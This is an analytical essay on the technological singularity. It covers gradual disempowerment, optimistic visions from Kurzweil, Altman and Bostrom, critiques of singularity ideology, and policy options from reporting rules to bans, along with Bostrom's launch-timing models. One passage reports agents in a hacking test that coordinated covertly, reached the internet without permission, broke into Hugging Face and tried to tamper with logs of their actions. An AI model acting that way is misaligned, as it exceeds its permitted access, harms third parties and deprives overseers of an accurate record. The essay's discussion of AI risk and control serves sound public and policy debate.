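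Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. If the economy grew twentyfold while the share that people control fell from all of it to a tenth, people would be twice as rich, but nine-tenths of the economy would serve purposes they hadn't chosen. This would be relative disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues consider an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living falls. They compare it to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more elaborate art than ever but have little influence in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs, or people live like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they can neither understand nor influence.

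Kulveit and colleagues argue in terms of influence and human preferences, but the comparison with cattle shows the connection to dignity most clearly. People in the position of cattle would still have their moral status, but nobody with power would need to respect it. Living comfortably at someone else's discretion also fits poorly with dignity as a quality, which Kolnai associated with quiet self-assertion.

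The weakest step in the argument is the claim that institutions would stop serving people they no longer needed. Rich countries support retired and severely disabled people whose labour they don't need. This is only partly reassuring, because the workers and voters who pay for pensions expect to grow old themselves. Countries that live on oil revenue are a closer comparison. Several Gulf monarchies provide generous services but little political voice, as Kulveit and colleagues would predict. Norway provides both services and political voice, but it was a democracy long before it found oil. These cases suggest that strong institutions can survive the change if they are in place beforehand, though even oil states still need some human workers and soldiers.

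*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people steadily lose power. Mass unemployment could instead lead to strikes or bans, or leave too few customers to pay for the next generation of AI. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that the companies' growing wealth would weaken such resistance. Either could be right, depending on whether people notice the change while their strikes and votes still have an effect. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial and argue that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of power, but they don't show that it is the likely outcome.

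Their scenario doesn't require an intelligence explosion, so the objections of Thorstad and others to accelerating growth barely affect it. It requires machines that can replace people in almost every role, and companies and governments willing to adopt them. If adoption takes decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the loss of influence would too. Even a loss that slow could be a deep enough change to count as a technological singularity.

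### What the optimists hope to gain

Kurzweil subtitled his 2005 book *When Humans Transcend Biology*, and he meant it as good news. He expects that merging with machines will let people live as long as they choose and think far better than they do now. He answers the fear that such people would no longer be human by defining humans as the species that tries to go beyond its limits, which would make transcending biology a distinctly human thing to do.

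Curing disease and extending healthy life would be enormous gains, and it isn't vain to want them, given what ageing does to people. But if going beyond limits is all that makes someone human, as Kurzweil's definition has it, then no change could make people less human, and the definition doesn't help anyone decide which changes to refuse. Ordinary medicine could also lengthen lives, and only the larger promise of minds far beyond today's depends on something like a singularity.

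In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman argues that takeoff has begun but that people will experience it as a series of manageable changes. He predicts that intelligence and energy will become abundant in the 2030s, while people go on loving their families, making things and swimming in lakes. He accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but expects the world to become rich enough to consider policies that nobody could afford before. His hope depends on developers first solving the alignment problem, so that AI systems do what people really want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

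On the loss of work, Altman says that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake, though the people who do them find them important. He expects our descendants' jobs to look equally odd to us. The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that only today's work is worthwhile. However, the machines Altman describes might be able to do the new jobs they create, which no earlier machine could. His better argument is that people care much more about other people than about machines. This suggests that there will still be demand for human nurses, teachers and performers, but not that they would have much power. The argument also comes from the head of a company that would sell the machines.

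In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom starts where Altman's essay ends. He supposes that the technical and political problems have been solved and asks what people would then be for. Losing paid work, which he calls shallow redundancy, is the smaller problem, since retired and wealthy people already manage without jobs. In deep redundancy, people would also lose the practical reason for almost every other effort. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or study if a machine could put the knowledge in their heads. Even parents might find that a machine looked after their children better than they could.

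He answers that life could still contain great pleasure and rich experience. People could do things for their own sake or set themselves artificial goals, as players do when they agree to the rules of a game. He adds that some purposes would survive because they depend on a particular person. For example, someone who has promised to visit a friend can't keep that promise by sending a better conversationalist.

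The last answer is the most convincing, because it doesn't require people to pretend that their effort matters. A mountaineer who could reach the summit in a second may still choose to climb, but knows that nothing depends on it unless someone, such as a friend, is waiting. Such ties might not be enough for everyone, particularly doctors, builders and others whose self-respect now rests on being needed by strangers. Bostrom is describing dignity as a quality under nearly ideal conditions. His equal claim to respect for all and everyone's share of the wealth would already have to be secure, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would be.

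### The singularity as ideology and as religion

Some critics argue that belief in the singularity already harms people, whether or not the event ever happens. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres (2024) argue that seven overlapping movements drive the race to build AGI. TESCREAL is an acronym for these movements, which include transhumanism, singularitarianism (the belief that a singularity will come and should go well), effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace their roots to twentieth-century eugenics, which ranked people by supposed quality and tried to breed better ones. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

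Gebru and Torres argue that promises to save or perfect humanity draw attention away from people whom the race to AGI already harms, such as badly paid workers who label training data and members of minorities whom biased systems treat unfairly. They would prefer systems with a narrow, clearly defined purpose, because engineers can test whether such a system does its job safely but can't write a complete test for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

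The origins of an idea don't determine whether it is true, and some of Huxley's successors have rejected the worst part of eugenics. Eugenic governments sterilised people by force, whereas Bostrom wants individuals to make their own choices about enhancement. The history also doesn't explain everyone's concern, since many people who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* have no connection with any of the seven movements.

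The criticism of ranking is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky and Bostrom compare Einstein with the village idiot, and Chalmers uses a mouse, to show how much room there may be above the human level. But readers who get used to placing minds on a single line may start to treat position on it as a measure of worth, which would harm people near the lower end long before any machine passed Einstein.

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci traces the predictions of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec to ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Both sets of writers feel alienated from the present world and expect a transcendent new one, where the saved will have purified bodies. In the technological version, people leave their slow and mortal bodies by moving their minds into machines.

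The resemblance is close enough to take seriously, and it helps to explain why the Vatican's theologians see transhumanism as a rival. It also shows how the story could slight people by treating the body and ordinary life as a faulty early stage. But it doesn't refute the prediction, since nuclear war would also resemble an ancient vision of the end of the world and is quite possible. The resemblance is a better reason to suspect wishful thinking in particular forecasts. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 at his predicted singularity in 2045, so he has a strong personal reason to hope it doesn't come twenty years later. That suspicion hardly applies to people such as Hinton, who dread what they predict.

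### Harms now and harms later

Gebru and Torres's argument is strongest if concern about future machines reduces concern about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether it does in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, using survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern.

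The experiments measured only what the public worries about, so they don't show how governments and charities divide their money, and a regulator with a small staff does have to choose between addressing present and future harms. But these harms often have the same cause. If a company can release a system without outside checks, a job applicant may suffer from its bias this year and everyone may suffer from a loss of control later. The Vatican discusses present and possible future AI in one document without treating them as competing concerns, and Kulveit and colleagues see today's addictive social media as an early form of the cultural harm they fear.

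| Loss | Who names it | Who would lose | Does it require a singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the future | *Statement on Superintelligence*; Kulveit and colleagues | everyone | No. The statement assumes superintelligence, and gradual disempowerment assumes only that AI can replace people in most roles |
| Usefulness and purpose | Kulveit and colleagues; Bostrom in *Deep Utopia*; Altman, for some jobs | workers first, then everyone | Not for jobs, but Bostrom's deep redundancy needs technology far beyond today's |
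| Recognition of equal worth | Leo XIV; the International Theological Commission; Gebru and Torres | people whom others judge less capable | No |
| Respect for people now | Gebru and Torres; the International Theological Commission | data workers, minorities and people with few opportunities | No. Belief in a singularity is enough for Gebru and Torres |

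## Whether the uncertainty calls for action now

Nobody knows whether an intelligence explosion is coming, but Chan and colleagues think governments should prepare for one anyway. Their reasoning comes down to four steps:

1. An intelligence explosion could happen within a few years.
2. Some of the harm it did could be impossible to undo.
3. Laws, institutions and physical defences can take years to build.
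4. Governments therefore have to start preparing before there is proof.

The claim about timing is only that an intelligence explosion could happen in the near term. Rejecting it requires confidence that none will, which is hard to justify when forecasts range from 2027 to after 2050.

The claim about irreversible harm needs more support. Chan and colleagues worry that threats could speed up more than defences. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to make a vaccine, ship it and give it to each person. They also worry about losing control of AI agents, and cite the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on hacking tests, each supposedly in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging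 Face to get private information and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Finally, a state with a modest lead in military research could turn it into a decisive one, and rivals who feared this might strike first.

The break-in fell well short of a permanent loss of control, which would require systems that kept running where nobody could shut them down. Chan and colleagues also give reasons why the worst might not happen. AI might become superhuman at hacking and mathematics long before it became superhuman in general, which would give people time to respond. It could also speed up safety research. Irreversible harm is therefore plausible but unproven, which is enough to support the argument for acting now if the chance of it isn't tiny.

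The slow pace of politics gives the third step some support. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. But some safeguards take longer than others. Within months, a legislature could require companies to report a few numbers, whereas building vaccine factories and developing methods for verifying a treaty take much longer. The technology may also have changed by the time slow institutions' rules take effect.

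### How likely an explosion would have to be

Even if the first three steps are right, the conclusion doesn't follow until someone compares the cost of preparing with its benefit. A measure is worth its cost if

p × c × L > K

where p is the chance of an intelligence explosion, c is how much the measure would lower the chance of catastrophe if one happened, L is the loss in a catastrophe, and K is the cost of the measure. The explosion therefore has to be more likely than K / (c × L).

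The figures below are invented to show how the threshold changes. In them, a catastrophe costs $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year.

| Measure | Assumed cost | Assumed cut in the chance of catastrophe | Explosion must be more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules | $1 billion | 0.1 percentage points | 1% |
| Safety requirements that slow research | $500 billion | 5 percentage points | 10% |
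| A long ban | $10 trillion | 20 percentage points | 50% |

The less burdensome a measure is, the lower the probability needed to justify it. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave an 11 percent chance that a change as large as the rise of humans would happen by 2040. That is only a rough stand-in for p, but on these figures it would easily justify reporting rules, just about justify the safety requirements and fall far short of justifying a ban.

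The thresholds depend heavily on L. If a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as assumed, every threshold falls to a tenth, and a ban makes sense at 5 percent. Someone who gives human survival infinite value gets a threshold of zero for any measure that helps at all, and so can't use this argument to choose between a reporting form and a worldwide ban. The most uncertain number is c, which nobody has measured. A badly designed measure might make catastrophe more likely, in which case c would be negative and no probability would justify the measure.

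### From reporting to prohibition

Visibility is the least demanding of Chan and colleagues' three priorities for changing what AI companies do. They want governments to consider making companies report standard figures to officials and independent auditors, including how much of their research AI does and how fast their algorithms improve. Companies would also report how they decide to use new systems internally, how they supervise them, and any incidents. More intrusive versions would have outsiders test each system before the company uses it internally, or place inspectors inside the company, as American nuclear and banking regulators do. Chan and colleagues think the case is strongest for companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research or exceed some threshold of ability at it.

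Some reporting rules already exist. California passed a transparency law for frontier AI in September 2025, and New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, existing frameworks either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. A legal duty to report would make outside research, such as METR's study of Anthropic, less dependent on a company's cooperation.

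Preparing society to adapt also does not change the pace of research. Chan and colleagues suggest emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and a loss of control over AI, along with funding for medical defences against engineered diseases. They also want safeguards on governments' use of AI, and access for citizens to AI that can help them detect and contest its unlawful use. Most of this would be useful even if AI progress slowed.

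Limits on pace are much more demanding. A government might let a company continue only if it monitors its automated research properly, consults more widely or keeps capability gains below a set amount in a given period. It could also require some research to run on computers with no outside connection, and work with data centres on ways to pause particular AI research jobs in an emergency. Chan and colleagues offer these as options to consider. Anthropic's threshold of a twofold speedup shows the weakness of leaving such limits to companies, because Anthropic both set the threshold and decided when it had met it.

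Countries could also agree on limits, but a treaty might not last unless each country could check that the others were complying. Chan and colleagues therefore call for research into verification, as well as shared incident reports and war games that simulate an intelligence explosion.

Prohibition is the most demanding option. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Common Dreams reports that it would outlaw the development and deployment of superintelligence, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules were in place, and create a new Cabinet-level agency. In November Sanders was still urging the new Democratic majority to enact such a ban. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom describes their proposal as a global ban, enforced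 by nations, on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. Their treaty would have no end date, though they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

Any ban on superintelligence has to define it before anyone has built it. During an intelligence explosion, a regulator who waited for a clearly superintelligent system would act too late, but an earlier ban would also catch less capable predecessors, including ones that do useful work. The bill deals with this by pausing all advanced AI in the meantime, which makes it more likely to work in time but also blocks much more useful work.

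### Bostrom on when to launch

In a 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom considers the harm that delay could do to people alive today. He thinks building superintelligence is better compared to a risky operation for severe heart disease than to Russian roulette, the comparison others have made. The patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without it. By his count, 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and a superintelligence that shared human aims could prevent most of those deaths.

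He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he supposes that everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. At a risk of 95 percent, a one-in-twenty chance of 1,400 years still averages 70 years, which is more than a certain 40. The answer depends heavily on the 1,400 figure. If success meant 60 years instead, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

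People can also wait, however, while researchers make the system safer.

#### Illustration: what a year's delay has to achieve

Suppose, using round numbers that are not Bostrom's, that there are 8 billion people, that 1 percent of them die of ordinary causes each year, and that a successful launch would end those deaths. About 80 million people would then die during a one-year delay. A catastrophe would kill all 8 billion, so lowering its probability by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. For people now alive, a year's delay would therefore save more lives than it loses only if it cut the risk of catastrophe by more than about one percentage point.

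If a year of safety work lowered the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 2 percent, it would save about 240 million lives on average, but 80 million people would die during the wait. If it lowered the risk only to 4.5 percent, it would save 40 million, half as many as would die during the wait. When the initial risk is higher, the reduction needed to offset these deaths is slightly smaller, because some of the people who died during the wait would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

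Four assumptions drive this result:

- Only people now alive count. If a catastrophe also prevented 80 billion future lives of equal importance, a cut of about a tenth of a percentage point would be enough.
- A successful launch ends ordinary deaths. If it prevented only half of them, the required cut would be half a point.
- Delay makes the launch safer. If a more careless developer used the time to catch up, the risk could rise.
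- Death is the only harm. A world in which everyone survived but machines made all the decisions would count as a complete success.

The last assumption leaves out most of what people mean when they say a singularity would threaten human dignity. Bostrom's fuller models allow the quality of life after a launch to vary, but someone still has to decide how much a person's say over their own future is worth.

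#### What the fuller models add

Bostrom uses a higher death rate, a constant 2.5 percent a year, which gives people 40 more years on average. The table shows the best waiting times from his basic model, taken from the forum version of his paper. Safety work cuts the remaining risk by the stated proportion each year, so a 10 percent cut lowers a 20 percent risk to 18 percent.

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
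|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

There is usually little point in waiting if safety work achieves almost nothing, and little need to wait long if it progresses very fast. The longest delays are worthwhile when progress is between these extremes and the initial risk is high. In the case where the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the first year of work would lower it by 2 percentage points, slightly more than the roughly 1.9 needed to make up for ordinary deaths. After eight months, the risk is falling only just fast enough to offset those deaths, so further waiting is no longer worthwhile.

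The death rate is therefore crucial, and a constant 2.5 percent is far too high for the next few years. It implies 200 million deaths a year, while 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million. Using the illustration's 1 percent in Bostrom's formula raises the best wait in the same case from eight months to about 8.6 years. A constant 1 percent is too low for later decades, when today's population will be older, so the best wait is probably between the two. Still, the model's result that short delays are best depends heavily on the simplifying assumption of a constant death rate.

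Under other assumptions, the best wait in the same case can be longer or shorter. If people value each year 3 percent less than the one before, the best wait is 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching at once is best. If additional years of life matter less to someone who already has many, the best wait is 1.1 years.

Bostrom also explains why a pause might be most useful just before launch. Until AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He expects very fast progress for weeks or months and fairly fast progress for about another year, before the easy problems run out. He sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version of his analysis, researchers don't know how dangerous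 the system is and have to learn from tests. The best plan is then a rule that allows launch after good results and requires more work after bad ones. This helps only if the people in charge are willing to follow the rule when the results are bad.

#### Who gets to choose the operation

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, ignores what people want and never mentions consent. He thinks most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life. In his view, nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't ask for unanimity, because that would amount to a ban.

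Bostrom largely accepts the point about future people. He wrote in a comment on the forum LessWrong that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance", and the paper states that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The objection about consent is stronger because it shows where the comparison with surgery fails. A patient accepts the risk of an operation for himself, whereas whoever launched a superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone.

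People also have different interests in the timing. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch than those who are young and comfortable. Developers' interests may differ too. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even greater risks. Better safety techniques might therefore lead such actors to launch sooner, leaving the overall risk no lower.

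### Whether the benefits are real enough to count

The draft book chapter *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* rejects some enthusiasts' proposal to accept more climate change now in order to power AI that will supposedly solve it later. Like some of Chalmers's critics, the chapter treats intelligence as many separate abilities, so a machine that is superhuman at some of them may lack others that a particular problem requires. A machine with every possible ability might need so much computing power and time that its answer to climate change would come too late, while a more limited machine might not find one at all.

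The chapter also argues that problems such as climate change and poverty are hard to solve partly because many people would have to act against their short-term interests. A solution would have to be effective, affordable and morally acceptable, and there may not be one. This is a good reply to Altman's claim, quoted in the chapter, that AI will end up "fixing the climate". Governments already know many ways to cut emissions, and a better plan wouldn't make them agree to act on it.

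It is a weaker reply to Bostrom, because curing Alzheimer's disease is mainly a scientific problem, and patients can take a drug without first persuading the rest of the world to change its behaviour. The chapter also goes too far when it says there is no reason to be confident that superintelligence is even possible, since it relies on the weaknesses of systems from 2024 and earlier. But its conclusion needs only the more modest claim that a speculative future benefit is not enough to justify known damage today. The same standard applies to Bostrom's 1,400 years. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that a successful launch would bring such medicine, most of the expected loss from waiting disappears.

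### Present harms, concentrated power and rivals

Another objection is that preparing for a singularity draws attention and money away from problems people already have. Thorstad suggests concentrating on issues with stronger evidence, such as biased systems, opaque decisions and disruption to jobs. He adds that the singularity hypothesis has already helped shift charitable giving from global health and development towards preventing AI catastrophes.

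The strength of the objection depends on the measure. A charity that gives a million dollars to AI safety can't spend that money on malaria nets, but a law that makes companies report incidents can reveal both biased systems and escaping ones. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, denies that superintelligence is coming at all and says the danger is the "technofascists" who control the technology. Someone who agrees with her still has reason to support Chan and colleagues' safeguards on government use of AI, because governments can use existing systems for mass surveillance.

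Her concern also applies to the remedies. A government that can slow AI research can slow some companies more than others, and Chan and colleagues warn that a badly written rule could let it restrain everyone except a favourite. Bostrom adds that a pause with an exemption for national security would push work towards the military, where there is less public oversight, and that enforcing a pause could require a powerful system of control. These dangers grow with the strength of the measure, since an agency that can shut down data centres has much more influence than an auditor who reads company reports. Rules that apply to every company above the same capability threshold, with independent auditors and courts to review decisions, would reduce favouritism but not eliminate it.

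Many people in the United States also argue that a slowdown would let China get there first. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up and supports a temporary global pause, replies that China is worried about the risks too. A shared fear makes an agreement possible, but each side would still benefit from cheating. Bostrom describes a more modest arrangement in which the two countries suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. A leading company could also pause by itself until its rivals caught up, which Bostrom finds relatively attractive because the pause ends automatically and needs no new authority. But he estimates the current lead at a few months, so such a pause could last only about that long.

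A pause could also make later progress more dangerous. If chips and algorithms kept improving while companies weren't allowed to train new systems, the end of the pause could bring a sudden jump in capabilities, and society would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first. The pause might also never end, if each new group of decision-makers found its own reasons to wait. Both risks are reasons to decide before a pause begins what conditions would end it.

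### Thorstad on leaving it until later

Thorstad thinks lower confidence in the singularity hypothesis should make the matter less urgent. One of his examples is the windfall clause, a commitment by AI companies to share profits above a certain level. If an intelligence explosion is coming, a few companies could soon control most of the world economy, and governments should make an enormous effort to get such clauses adopted. If AI develops more slowly, the clauses remain important but can wait longer.

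He applies the same reasoning to catastrophic risk. Safety methods for today's systems may be useless for whatever replaces them, just as methods for the rule-based programs of earlier decades might be largely irrelevant to modern AI. People in the future will know more, have more money and, with luck, face fewer urgent problems such as extreme poverty, so it could be better to leave the work to them.

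This is a good argument against spending heavily on detailed protection from a machine that may be fifty years away. It is weaker against collecting information, because future governments will be better informed only if someone keeps records in the meantime. It also depends on there being enough time to leave the problem to those governments. Thorstad published the paper in 2024, before companies gave AI a substantial share of their research, and if an intelligence explosion happened in the early 2030s, many of the officials now in office would have to deal with it.

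Chan and colleagues suggest making preparations now and activating them as evidence comes in, which would not require settling that disagreement. A legislature could pass limits on automated research that take effect only if the reported pace of progress crosses a set level. Thorstad could expect the limits never to apply, while Lifland and colleagues could expect them to apply within a year or so. Choosing the level is difficult because, as Ord showed, the early stages of an explosion can look like ordinary fast growth. A trigger that left enough time to respond would therefore also produce some false alarms.
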